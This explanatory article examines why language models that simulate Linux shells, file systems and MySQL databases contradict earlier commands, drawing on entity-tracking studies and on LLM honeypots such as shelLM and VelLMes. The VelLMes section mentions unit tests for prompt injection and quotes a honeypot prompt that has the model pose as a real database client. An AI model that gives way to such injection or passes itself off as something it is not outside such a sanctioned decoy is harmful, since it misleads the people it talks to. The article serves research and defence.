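# Consistency failures of language models that simulate shells, file systems and databases

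## What a language model must keep track of when it plays a computer

A user can ask a large language model, a program that continues text, to simulate a computer. The user types a command, and the model writes what a Linux machine, a file system or a database would print. Nothing runs the command, so a reply can look right by itself and still contradict earlier commands, for instance by listing a file that the user has just deleted.

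The idea became widely known in December 2022, within days of OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT. On 3 December, Jonas Degrave, a research scientist at DeepMind, showed that a short prompt could make ChatGPT act like a Linux terminal, the text window where a user types commands. According to Ars Technica's *No Linux?* (2022), the prompt told ChatGPT to reply only with what the terminal should show, inside one block of code. It was not to add explanations or type commands of its own. The user would put anything he wanted to say in English in curly brackets. The first command was `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory.

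Much of what followed worked. Degrave created a text file and could read the text back. He had the imaginary machine save a one-line Python program to a file and run it, and it printed 33, the correct value of 6 × 5 + 3. He also ran a small Docker container (a packaged program with its own file system), pinged the BBC, and used a text browser to reach an invented copy of ChatGPT on an invented internet. Ars Technica repeated the experiment on the Monday and could create directories, move between them and install imaginary software. Simon Willison (2022) called the results "surprisingly realistic", while Hackaday's *A VM In An AI* (2022) used the word "illusion".

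The most useful record of what went wrong comes from Radford Neal, who posted his whole session of 4 December in a LessWrong forum thread asking whether the demonstration was real. In that session, the model also handled several steps correctly that are not trivial to get right from text alone. Neal wrote a small C program to a file, compiled it and ran it, and it printed "ho ho". He then used a command to change every h in the source code to a g, and the recompiled program printed "go go". When he moved a compiled program to another directory, it ran from the new location but no longer from the old one.

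ChatGPT made many mistakes in the same session. Neal saved two files, `x` and `y`, in the directory `/tmp` and never deleted them, but a later listing of `/tmp` omitted both. He got "Permission denied" on a file that any user can normally read, even though he was acting as root, the administrator account that can access almost everything on a Linux system. He stored the letters A, X, T and H in four files, `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`. ChatGPT first printed the contents correctly, then a mix of names and contents, then the contents correctly again, and then only the names. Neal also copied the first 15 characters of a source file into a new file and appended "veeeeely". Those 15 characters end just before the text that the program prints, so the new program should have printed only "veeeeely", but it printed "go veeeeely". The "go" matches an earlier version of the source file, which Neal had since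 overwritten.

Others in the thread had trouble with the imaginary internet connection, and one person got through only after looking up a site's IP address by hand. Another compared the chatbot to a friend who plays the same game without taking notes on which files exist. The chatbot is nearly four years old, so its failures don't show how often present models fail. But the task still requires the same bookkeeping, and keeping track of details like which files exist is central to it.

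Although a real Linux machine costs very little, simulating a computer with a language model has two main uses. The first is in honeypots, decoy computers or services that security teams run to attract intruders and record what they do. A decoy with a fixed set of answers is cheap, but an attacker may soon notice what is missing. *Chatbots in a Honeypot World* (McKee and Noever, 2023) proposed letting a language model answer instead, and reused Degrave's prompt almost word for word in ten demonstrations that covered Windows, Macintosh and a Python notebook as well as Linux. The paper showed that this was feasible but did not measure how long the simulation would fool anyone, and a contradiction is one of the signs that can expose it. The second use is in training and testing AI agents, systems in which a language model issues commands to get a task done. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long,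 Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code, data or infrastructure of the system an agent should practise on may be unavailable, while records of past interactions with it survive. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes agents that learn by trial and error against a model standing in for the real environment. If deleted files reappear in that simulation, an agent may wrongly learn to expect the same in the real environment.

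### State, transition and observation

A shell is a program that reads typed commands and starts other programs. Between commands, it keeps a good deal of information that never appears on the screen. It has a working directory, which determines which files the `ls` command lists by default. It has variables, including the list of directories where it looks for programs. It runs as a particular user. It also keeps track of whether the last command succeeded, which permissions to give new files, and which processes (running programs) it has started in the background.

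The file system adds information that persists after the shell exits. For each file it stores the contents, an owner and a group, the size, the times of the last change and the last access, and permission bits, which are yes-or-no flags for whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. Directories have owners and permission bits too. Many of these items depend on one another. Adding a line to a file changes its contents, size and modification time, so a simulator must update all three. In Neal's session, a file containing the word "hi" appeared in a listing with a size of 2 bytes. The correct size is 3 bytes, because the command that wrote the word also writes a line break.

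A database has a schema (its tables, their columns and the type of data in each), the rows in those tables, and constraints, which are rules such as "every order must belong to an existing customer". It may also have open transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. In most databases, a user who deletes a row inside an open transaction stops seeing it immediately, but other users still see it. If the first user cancels the transaction, that user sees the row again. The right answer to the same query therefore depends on who asks and whether the transaction is still open, so a simulator has to keep track of both versions of the table until the transaction ends.

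All of this is the state: everything a system must remember for its next answer to be right. Write *s* for the state before a command and *a* for the command (the *a* stands for action). A deterministic machine then does two things:

s′ = T(s, a)

o = O(s, a)

The transition function T gives the change that the command makes, and s′ is the state afterwards. The function O gives the observation *o*, the text that the user sees. Long and colleagues write the same relation with probabilities, which allows for commands whose results vary from run to run.

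T and O should be kept separate because they can differ greatly. Deleting a file with `rm` changes the state and normally prints nothing. Reading a file with `cat` may print a thousand lines and changes nothing except, perhaps, the time of last access. A mistyped command prints an error and leaves the files unchanged. Long and colleagues give the example of deleting a file called `report.txt`. The deletion may produce no informative output, but a later attempt to read the file should fail. Earlier outputs may not show that the file is gone, so the change has to be worked out when it happens or afterwards from the command.

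Working it out afterwards is possible in principle. If s₀ is the state at the start, the state after three commands is

s₃ = T(T(T(s₀, a₁), a₂), a₃)

and so on for any number. Anyone who knows s₀, the rule T and the full list of commands can recompute the current state from the beginning. For a deterministic system the old outputs add nothing. The catch is that the recomputation gets longer with every command, and that in most simulations nobody has ever written down s₀.

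### Working from a record and working from the transcript

An ordinary program stores the state *s* and overwrites it after each command, so it doesn't need the history to process the next one. ChatGPT in December 2022 had no such store. Ars Technica explained that each new prompt included the whole conversation up to that point, and the model continued the text.

This is history-conditioned simulation: the model gets only the transcript so far and must infer the current state from it. Long and colleagues give the general form as

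ô ~ p(· | d, h, a)

where *d* is a description of the environment, *h* the history of commands and replies, *a* the new command, and ô the predicted output. There is no *s* in the formula. And in a live session the replies in *h* are the model's own, so a wrong reply becomes part of the evidence for the next one. *ReconPotBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated Linux hosts, uses this arrangement: in the second and third rounds of each test the model receives the earlier commands together with the outputs that it generated for them.

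A hobby project, *Filesystem Backed by an LLM*, applies the same arrangement to a file system that other programs on the computer can use. Whenever a program reads or writes a file there, the project's code sends a request to one of OpenAI's models. The code keeps a log of past operations instead of storing the files on disk, and it includes the whole log in every request. The log also records errors, so that access to a file, once denied, stays denied.

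The programmer gives an example in which the model assembles a file from two writes. The first puts "123" and a line break at the start of the file, and the second puts "456" and a line break at position 4, directly after the first. In the log, a later read returns "123456" and one line break. A real file would also have the line break after "123". The example was meant to show the method working, and the single missing character is easy to overlook.

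Even a model that tracks the transcript perfectly cannot reliably stay consistent with hidden information that the transcript doesn't determine. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent whose replies depend only on the public conversation. The agent hosts a game of Hangman, in which the host picks a secret word and answers guesses about its letters. Suppose the conversation so far fits two words, and the player guesses a letter found in only one of them. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret, but the agent sees the same conversation either way. Each possible reply therefore has the same probability whichever word is the secret, and the agent cannot guarantee a correct reply in both cases, even by choosing at random. Baldelli and colleagues tested this by splitting conversations into parallel branches and asking about a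 different candidate word in each. Standard chat models failed the test regardless of size.

When a language model simulates a computer, the details the user has not yet looked at are undecided. Suppose a listing has shown a 214-byte file, `notes.txt`, that nobody has opened. Its text does not exist yet. This is usually harmless, because the model can invent any plausible text of the right length when the user first opens the file. It becomes a problem when an earlier answer limits what the text can be. If the model has already printed a checksum for the file (a short code computed from the contents), the invented text must produce the same checksum, and finding such a text is practically hopeless.

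The theorem applies less strongly to effects of commands that are visible in the transcript. If the user typed a sentence into a file, the transcript contains that sentence, and the proof doesn't rule out a model getting it right. The proof also assumes that the secret could have been either word, so it doesn't cover an agent that always picks the same one. A designer can similarly fix a simulator's initial state, s₀, by writing it into the prompt. The terminal prompt in *Qwen-AgentWorld* does this in part by supplying a snapshot of the machine at the start, with the operating system version and the initial contents of the screen.

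The more thorough alternative is explicit state, a record of the current state that a system keeps outside the transcript and updates after each command. In Trace2Env, a simulator built by Long and colleagues, a language model proposes each command's output and a list of changes to the record. Separate code checks the changes against known rules on a copy of the record before making them permanent. The system also keeps the old exchanges and a fixed store of knowledge about how the environment behaves, drawn from recordings of the real system. Long and colleagues report that Trace2Env improves on ordinary prompting across nine environments. It is hard to tell from that comparison how much of the gain is due to the explicit state, since Trace2Env also used the store of knowledge.

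Trace2Env keeps a deliberately incomplete record. If the record has no entry for a file, the simulator treats the file as unknown rather than absent, because nobody could list every file on a machine in advance, and a user may ask for one that the record does not mention. The simulator must therefore record deletions explicitly. If it only removed the entry for `report.txt`, the file would become unknown again, and the next request for it could bring it back with new contents.

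### One session, command by command

The session below illustrates the outputs that a real machine would give; no model produced it. It uses bash, the usual Linux shell. The user begins as root in the directory `/srv`, which contains nothing called `lab`. The machine has a second account, `bob`, and no add-on that suggests corrections for mistyped commands.

| | Command | Correct output | State on which the output depends |
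|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `mkdir -m 777 lab` | (nothing) | `/srv` has no entry called `lab`, and root may write there |
| 2 | `cd lab` | (nothing) | `lab` exists and is a directory |
| 3 | `echo secret > key.txt` | (nothing) | the working directory, and the user's right to create files in it |
| 4 | `chmod 600 key.txt` | (nothing) | the file exists, and the current user may change its permissions |
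| 5 | `ls -l key.txt` | `-rw------- 1 root root 7 Nov 20 10:04 key.txt` | permission bits, owner, group, size and modification time |
| 6 | `su bob` | (nothing) | the list of accounts; the current user is root, so there is no request for a password |
| 7 | `cat key.txt` | `cat: key.txt: Permission denied` | the current user, and the file's owner and permission bits |
| 8 | `cta key.txt` | `bash: cta: command not found` | the programs on the machine and the directories that the shell searches |
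| 9 | `rm -f key.txt` | (nothing) | the permission bits of the directory `lab` |
| 10 | `ls` | (nothing) | the working directory and what is left in it |

Seven of the ten correct outputs in this session are blank, so a program that always printed nothing would get 70 per cent of them right without keeping any state.

The other three depend on earlier commands. In the fifth output, the permissions `-rw-------` follow from the fourth command and mean that only the owner may read and write the file. The owner is root because root ran the third command. The size is 7 bytes because "secret" has six letters and `echo` adds a line break.

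The refusal at the seventh command depends on facts set by three earlier commands: who created the file, what its permissions are, and who the current user is. None of those commands printed anything. The word "secret" appears a few lines earlier in the transcript, and a model that relies on how such sessions usually continue could easily print it.

The ninth command succeeds, even though Bob cannot read the file he is deleting. On Linux, the right to delete a file comes from the permissions of the directory that holds it, and the first command opened `lab` to everyone by setting its permissions to 777. This time the likely mistake is to refuse Bob again. To avoid it, a model working from the transcript must use a detail from eight commands earlier that has had no visible effect since.

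Suppose the simulator wrongly prints "Permission denied" for the ninth command, which should delete `key.txt`. On a real machine the file would be gone, so the tenth command would print nothing. But the user has just read that the deletion failed, so the only consistent output is `key.txt`. After that one mistake, the simulator's response to the tenth command cannot both match a real machine and agree with what it has already printed.

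The last four commands are much easier to simulate with an explicit record of the state. After the sixth command, the record might read: user bob; working directory `/srv/lab`; `lab` owned by root, permissions 777; `key.txt` owned by root, permissions 600, contents "secret" and a line break. The simulator must still apply the rules of Linux, such as the rule about deletion, but it no longer has to reconstruct these facts.

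### Contradictions, and values that nobody could predict

No simulator could work out the time in the fifth output, 10:04, unlike the other items there. The same is true of random numbers, the time a signal takes to reach a distant server, and process numbers, which depend on everything the machine has started since it was switched on. A simulator that prints 11:32 where the real machine printed 10:04 has not contradicted anything.

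Once the model has made up a value, it must treat that value as part of the computer's state. If it listed `key.txt` with the time 11:32, it must show the same time when the user lists the file again without touching it. A file made later in the session must not carry an earlier time, unless someone has changed the clock or the file's date. A background process listed with the process ID 4127 must keep that ID until it ends. Likewise, the model can choose the contents of a file that nobody has opened, but once it has shown them, they must stay the same until something changes the file.

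Facts about the outside world can be equally inaccessible to a simulator. Degrave's imaginary machine gave 1.12.1 as the current version of PyTorch, a widely used programming library. Hackaday took this to be the version from the time of the model's training. Degrave had noted that the version was released in August 2022, almost a year after he understood the training data to end. In either case, the model could not have obtained the number by keeping better track of the session.

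Some of the errors Neal reports are miscalculations that involve neither lost state nor unpredictable values. When he asked for the numbers from 7 to 22 that contain the digit 1, ChatGPT printed 11, 17 and 21 and left out eight others, although the command didn't depend on any file or earlier command. Other errors are contradictions. One listing omits `x` and `y`, although both files had appeared on the screen and no command had removed them. The file `b` holds an X in one answer and a B in another.

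Scoring a simulator by comparing its text with a real machine's can misjudge its consistency. A strict comparison marks a wrong clock time as an error even if it contradicts nothing else in the session. It also accepts a blank reply to `rm -f key.txt` whether or not the simulator has kept track of the deletion, which becomes visible only in later output, such as the next `ls`.

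## Why state gets lost: experiments on state tracking

A model that works from a transcript has to work out the current state again each time it answers. For example, in an empty directory, `touch a b c` creates three empty files, `rm b` deletes one, and `mv c d` renames another. If the user then types `ls`, the correct output is `a` and `d`. All four names appear in the transcript, so copying every file name from it would give the wrong answer.

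Most language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a fixed number of stages called layers. The model cuts the transcript into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector using information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

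To answer the `ls` above, the model must therefore gather the three created files, remove `b` and replace `c` with `d` in one pass through the layers, before it prints the first name. It can use the vectors at earlier positions but cannot revise them, so the vectors for `touch a b c` stay the same after the deletion.

In principle, the model could keep a running state by storing the directory's current contents in the vectors at each command. But each update needs the result of the one before. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that this pushes the state into ever deeper layers, where shallower layers cannot use it. If every update took one layer, a model with 80 layers would run out of layers after about 80 commands.

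### Objects in boxes

In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) tested state tracking with boxes, which work much like directories. Each scenario describes what is in seven boxes and then lists 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model must complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 scenarios at random and wrote a question about every box after every operation, so they could plot accuracy against the number of operations that had affected a box.

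Kim and Schuster also separated the boxes whose contents had changed from those still in their initial state. Their reanalysis of a 2021 experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas shows why this matters. In that experiment, a classifier read the contents of beakers from a model's internal vectors and was right about 75% of the time. But in 87.6% of cases the beaker was either unchanged or empty, which is easy to guess. On the remaining cases, accuracy was 3.1%. Similarly, a terminal session full of blank outputs can make a simulator look more accurate than it is.

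Of the main models in the box test, only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline of guessing among the objects mentioned with the box. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the box's exact contents in more than 25% of cases. GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description. Kim and Schuster also tried an operation that moves "the contents of" a box without naming them, like moving everything in a directory with `mv *`. With this operation, GPT-3.5 did better than guessing at first, but its advantage shrank quickly as the number of operations grew.

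These scores are out of date. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) repeats the box test on newer model families, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek, and links success to training on program code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) challenges the idea that tracking needs billions of parameters and large amounts of code. It replaces the numbered boxes with naturalistic stories, on which even small models do far better than the earlier results suggested. A terminal transcript is probably closer to the box test than to the stories, since it consists of short, explicit commands and a simulator has to get the names exactly right.

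### How models combine the changes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used the box task to study how models reach their answers. They trained probes, small classifiers that extract a particular fact from a model's internal vectors, and applied them at the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, the probes detected whether an object was in the box in question with almost 90% accuracy (chance is 50%). When used to identify which box held an object, they were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. The model had worked out the contents of one box but had no usable record of the others. The probes also found no running state at the earlier operations. The model seems to gather the relevant changes only when the question identifies the relevant box.

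This method breaks down on deletions. Tang and colleagues found that the model attaches something like a "removed" tag to the object's name, regardless of which box the object was removed from. This shortcut is harmless in the original box test because there is only one object of each kind, so they wrote 300 examples for each of three situations in which the shortcut should fail. The percentages below show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone. The file operations are analogies and were not part of the test.

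| Situation | Similar case with files | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it; the hat is in another box | `rm` fails in one directory, and a file of that name exists in another | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and one pill is removed | Two directories each have a `config.txt`, and the user deletes one | 56% | 27% |
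| A peach is removed from one box and then put into another | The user deletes a file and then creates one of the same name elsewhere | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag inside the model restored the missing object in 59 to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag causes them. It worked less well for the peach, where the model must also get the order of the operations right. Both models are older than the current leading ones, and neither wrote out any reasoning in this test, so the percentages don't predict what a simulator would do today. The experiment does show a specific way deleting one file could make another disappear.

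Models can learn a more systematic method if they train on a suitable task. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small transformers to follow three or five objects through 100 rearrangements and give the order after each one. They worked out what traces several possible algorithms would leave in a transformer's internal vectors, then looked for these traces with probes and by replacing vectors from one sequence with vectors from another.

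The models showed no sign of updating the order one step at a time. Some combined neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. This works because a model can calculate the joint effect of two rearrangements without knowing the starting order. Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven doublings are enough for 100 rearrangements (2⁷ = 128). Other models first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a similar grouping to find the right order among those left.

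Both kinds of model were accurate up to a certain sequence length, usually close to the longest in their training data, and then accuracy dropped steeply. The models that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally did worse on longer sequences. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods on ordinary text, but the box results suggest that they often don't. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model has less need to build up a state when the operations name every object explicitly, as most shell commands do.

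### The limit on fixed depth, and what written steps change

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps probably cannot do some kinds of state tracking. It processes all positions in parallel, one layer after another, so the number of sequential steps is fixed however long the input is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2022) proves that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a very large number of simple parallel processors can solve in a fixed number of rounds. Tracking five objects through an arbitrary series of rearrangements is widely believed to lie outside that class.

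The result applies to models that have a fixed number of layers regardless of input length, whose numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of that length, and that answer without writing anything first. It also depends on these problems lying outside TC⁰, which is a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). Under these assumptions, no choice of parameters makes the model right on every sequence.

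But the theoretical limit is much less severe for real sessions, because their length is bounded. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) calculates how long a sequence a model of a given depth can handle when the problem has a fixed number of possible states. In its construction, 32 layers are enough for sequences of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, or roughly four extra layers each time the length doubles. The theorem therefore can't explain why a large model loses a file after ten commands. Parameters that track the state correctly may exist, but training does not necessarily find them.

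Writing intermediate steps loosens the limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. In the example at the start of this section, the model could write "a, b, c" after the first command, "a, c" after the second and "a, d" after the third. Each step then needs only the last written state and one new command, and the model can use all its layers again for each step. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a model can follow any system with a fixed, finite set of states if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. The paper also shows that written steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently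 Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar result, which explicitly covers rearrangements of five objects.

Degrave's prompt allowed only terminal output, so the model could not write out intermediate steps. Current reasoning models can write them before the visible answer, even under the same prompt. Models have also become better at answering without them. *Think Fast* (2026), which covers many kinds of task, reports that leading models can now, without writing out any reasoning, do tasks that take people minutes, and that the length of the tasks models can do this way has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

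Current models still fail on long sequences of certain updates. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which sorts updates into four levels:

- values that are set once and never change
- values that a new value overwrites, as when a user replaces the contents of a file
- values that depend on their own previous value, such as a counter
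- values that depend on other variables, as when two variables swap contents

All four versions of a problem come from the same source and have the same number of variables and the same update positions, so differences in score mostly reflect the type of update. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on fixed and overwritten values. On counters and swaps, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

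That is encouraging for simulated terminals, where many commands just create, overwrite or delete something. Renaming and copying are closer to the swaps, because one name takes over what another held. The result for counters is harder to explain. According to the same paper's theory, an idealised transformer can track counters at any length without writing out any steps, so the fixed-depth limit doesn't explain the models' errors. The models may have written too few steps or made mistakes along the way, and the published scores don't separate the two.

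Scores on StateBench also depend on the wording. In tests of smaller open models, the same sequence of updates was much harder to track when written as changes to spreadsheet cells than as the simple variable assignments of an older benchmark. Using either score to estimate how accurately a model simulates a terminal would be risky.

### Other proposed causes

Several other explanations have some support, although most of them have not been tested on simulated terminals in the studies described here.

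Part of the transcript may be missing from the model's input. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a chat program may drop the oldest part of a long session. If the command that created a file is gone, the model can't reliably recover the file from the rest. Missing text does not explain the errors with boxes, because Kim and Schuster made sure that every description fitted into the models' input. It may have contributed to the errors in Neal's session, but that is a guess.

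Random sampling may also cause state to get lost. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If a model gives a correct file name a probability of 90%, sampling will produce something else one time in ten. State can also get lost without sampling, since Tang and colleagues always took the most likely token in the deletion tests and still saw high failure rates. How many extra errors sampling causes in a simulated shell is still conjecture.

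A model may also print what such commands usually return in its training text. That text includes many listings of `/tmp`, and a typical one does not contain the two files that Neal had just saved there. This explanation is plausible, but these experiments did not test it. Kim and Schuster chose a task in which common knowledge, such as eggs ending up in a bowl, does not help. Their results show that models lose track even without the influence of typical outputs, but do not measure how strong that influence is in a terminal. One could measure it by running the same session twice, once with common file names and contents and once with odd ones.

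Finally, chatbot training rewards answers people find helpful, which might make a model more likely to print a file's contents when the right reply is an error message or nothing at all. This is also conjecture. The closest evidence is Kim and Schuster's comparison of OpenAI models. The models trained on code tracked the boxes better whether or not they had also been trained on human feedback, so feedback did not produce the ability. The comparison did not test whether feedback makes a simulator worse at printing errors.

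### Updating a state that is given

In all of these explanations, the model has trouble recovering the state from text. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) removed that difficulty by giving GPT-4 the complete, correct state of a text game as structured data, together with one action and, in most conditions, the rules. GPT-4 had to predict the next state. The sample contained 2,954 transitions from 31 games about everyday science, split into static transitions (nothing changes) and dynamic ones (something changes).

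GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9% of dynamic transitions, where the state changes. With the same setup, it predicted 63.5% of static transitions, where the state stays the same. When it had to write only what changed instead of the full state, its accuracy rose to 73.9% on static transitions but fell to 51.6% on dynamic ones.

Wang and colleagues also separated the direct effects of an action from the changes the environment then makes by itself. For example, turning on a tap directly changes the tap, and water then fills the cup under it. GPT-4 correctly predicted up to 77.1% of the direct dynamic changes, but at most 49.7% of the others. Many errors involved arithmetic, such as calculating the temperature of heated water. A Linux machine has similar processes, like a background job that writes a file while the user is doing something else.

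In a small comparison with people, four of the paper's authors attempted transitions from five games on which GPT-4 had done badly. They got 80% right, against 49% for GPT-4. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4 would fail about half of it, so the gap is weak evidence about the games as a whole. GPT-4 is also long out of date, but newer models still do worse when the state changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) reports that seven of them, with reasoning switched on, got the stored records right in 99 to 100% of cases where nothing changed and in only 19 to 25% of those where something did. Models would still make these errors with an explicit state. Training on recorded terminal sessions, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, is one attempt to reduce them.

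### Errors over a whole session

Even a fairly accurate simulator will make a mistake sooner or later. Suppose it gets each step right with probability 0.95 and errors are independent of one another. The chance that a session of 20 steps contains no error is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. After 14 steps it is already below one half. For 90% of 20-step sessions to be free of error, the simulator would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step. Wang and colleagues did the same sum with GPT-4's best score and found that after 10 steps accuracy would be 0.599¹⁰, less than 1%. Their figure applies only if all ten steps are dynamic, because static steps were easier.

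Independence is a doubtful assumption, and without it the result can be higher or lower. Some sessions are harder than others. If the simulator never errs in half of them and is right 90% of the time at each step in the other half, its average is still 95%, but about 56% of the 20-step sessions have no errors. Steps within a session also differ in difficulty. If 16 steps change nothing and are always right, and four state-changing operations are each right 75% of the time, the average is again 95%, but the share of sessions without an error falls to 0.75⁴, or about 32%. The experiments with boxes and rearrangements also suggest that later steps are harder, because there are more changes to combine.

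Errors can also cause further errors, because a live session keeps the model's wrong replies in the transcript. This doesn't change the 36% figure for error-free sessions, provided the 95% was measured on correct histories, because a session stops being error-free at its first mistake. It does change the number of mistakes that follow. Wang and colleagues could not observe this effect because they used a teacher-forced evaluation, supplying the correct state before every prediction so that earlier mistakes did not carry over. Measuring the damage from a first mistake requires a free-running evaluation, in which the simulator continues from its own past outputs.

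## shelLM and VelLMes: simulated shells and databases judged by people

A honeypot that uses a language model to generate its responses is a free-running test of that model, and the person using the honeypot may be looking for mistakes.

McKee and Noever proposed such decoys but did not build one that an intruder could log in to. shelLM appeared in 2023. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of honeypots that use language models, describes it as the first working system.

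Intruders reach shelLM through SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote Linux machine. A program sends each command and the session so far to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-16k. The prompt contains a step-by-step description of how a Linux terminal behaves, a few sample outputs, and an instruction to think in steps, and it repeats the most important instructions several times. The developers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so the model almost always picks the most likely token.

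shelLM has no explicit state. Its only memory is the text of the session, which the program saves at the end and puts back into the prompt when the next session begins. If an intruder creates a file on Monday and logs in again on Tuesday, the file should still be there, provided that the model keeps track of it. The whole history also has to fit into the roughly 16,000 tokens that this model can read at once.

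### Twelve people looking for mistakes

The developers asked twelve people with varying experience in security to log in and say whether each command's output looked like a honeypot's. The participants knew from the start that they were using a honeypot. They typed 226 commands in total, between 12 and 38 each. Specialists in Linux and security then judged the same outputs.

The specialists found that 42 of the 226 outputs exposed the simulation, and the participants had caught 41 of those. The participants also flagged 17 outputs that the specialists thought a real machine could have printed. Both groups accepted the remaining 167.

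From this, the developers calculated an accuracy of 92% and concluded that people find such a honeypot hard to tell from a real system. But the 92% is the share of outputs on which participants and specialists agreed, (167 + 41) / 226. A honeypot that made obvious mistakes in every reply would score 100%. It is more useful to know that 42 of the 226 outputs, about 19%, gave the simulation away, or three to four per person. An intruder who didn't suspect a simulation might have missed some of them.

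Common commands such as `ls`, `pwd` and `whoami` always gave the expected output, but `w`, which lists logged-in users, returned a syntax error. Files in `/proc`, where Linux reports on its running processes and hardware, were inconsistent with files in `/etc`, which holds the machine's settings. The developers attributed some of the odd behaviour to the randomness of language models. But the temperature was set to 0, which left little randomness, so gaps in the model's knowledge and the difficulty of tracking state from text are more likely causes.

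In one false alarm, a participant asked for `.bashrc`, a file of personal shell settings, and took its absence as a sign of a honeypot, although real systems with a different shell often lack it. In another, an output looked suspicious because a directory held few files, which is normal on a small system.

### VelLMes and its unit tests

In *VelLMes*, Sladić, Valeros and colleagues (2025) made shelLM part of a larger system. VelLMes also imitates MySQL, a widely used database; POP3, a protocol for collecting email; and HTTP, the protocol of the web. Each service has its own prompt. The shell now runs on a version of GPT-3.5 that the team fine-tuned, meaning they trained it further on examples of the task.

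As the replayed history grew, the model became more likely to forget parts of it, and sometimes parts of its own instructions. Fine-tuning addressed this by letting the model work with a much shorter prompt. When the history fills the model's input, VelLMes deletes it and the next session starts on a new simulated machine. An intruder who came back at that point would find all their files gone. Sladić and colleagues accept this for now because filling the input takes a long time.

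The team tested the services with unit tests, small checks that each cover one behaviour. The shell tests cover creating and changing files, moving between directories, invalid commands, and prompt injection (input written to make the model abandon its instructions). Each test checks for text that any correct reply must contain, checks the length of the reply, or compares the replies to several commands. The team ran every set of tests once in a single continuous session and once with a new session for each test.

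| Service | Model | Passed in one session | Passed in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | GPT-3.5 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Shell | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Shell | GPT-4 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| MySQL | GPT-3.5 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| MySQL | GPT-4 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| POP3 | GPT-3.5 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| POP3 | GPT-4 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| HTTP | GPT-3.5 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
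| HTTP | GPT-4 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Several scores are better in the continuous session, although a longer transcript might be expected to make the task harder. Perhaps the earlier replies served as examples of the right format. A session of ten or twelve tests is also too short to show much forgetting, and a check for expected text can miss a contradiction. For example, a test that creates `notes.txt` and then looks for that name in a listing passes even if every other file has disappeared.

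### The simulated MySQL server

The MySQL prompt tells the model to act as the command-line client, where a user types queries and reads the results. The model must never write in sentences or reveal that it is not a real client. It must check whether each input is a valid command and answer invalid ones with the error that MySQL would give. Every reply must end with `mysql>`, which the client shows when it is ready for input. The database belongs to an invented IT company, and the prompt repeatedly forbids generic names for its tables and entries, because interesting data may keep an intruder busy.

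The tests had the model move around the database and read, create, update and delete tables and their fields. Suppose an intruder deletes one row from a table of 40 customers. MySQL reports only that the query succeeded and affected one row. If the intruder then asks for the number of customers, the answer must be 39, and a full listing must contain exactly the 39 remaining rows. A real server gets both answers from the same stored table, while the model has to work out each one from the transcript.

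Both models passed all ten tests in a continuous session, but ten short tests cover very little of what a database does. Judging by their published description, the tests did not include open transactions, for example. The prompt's rule that every reply must end with `mysql>` would also cause errors if followed literally, because the real client shows `->` and waits for the rest when a user presses Enter before finishing a statement.

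VelLMes saves the history of each service in a separate file, and nothing in the published design keeps the services consistent. An intruder with access to both the shell and the database service might create a database and then look for its files in the shell.

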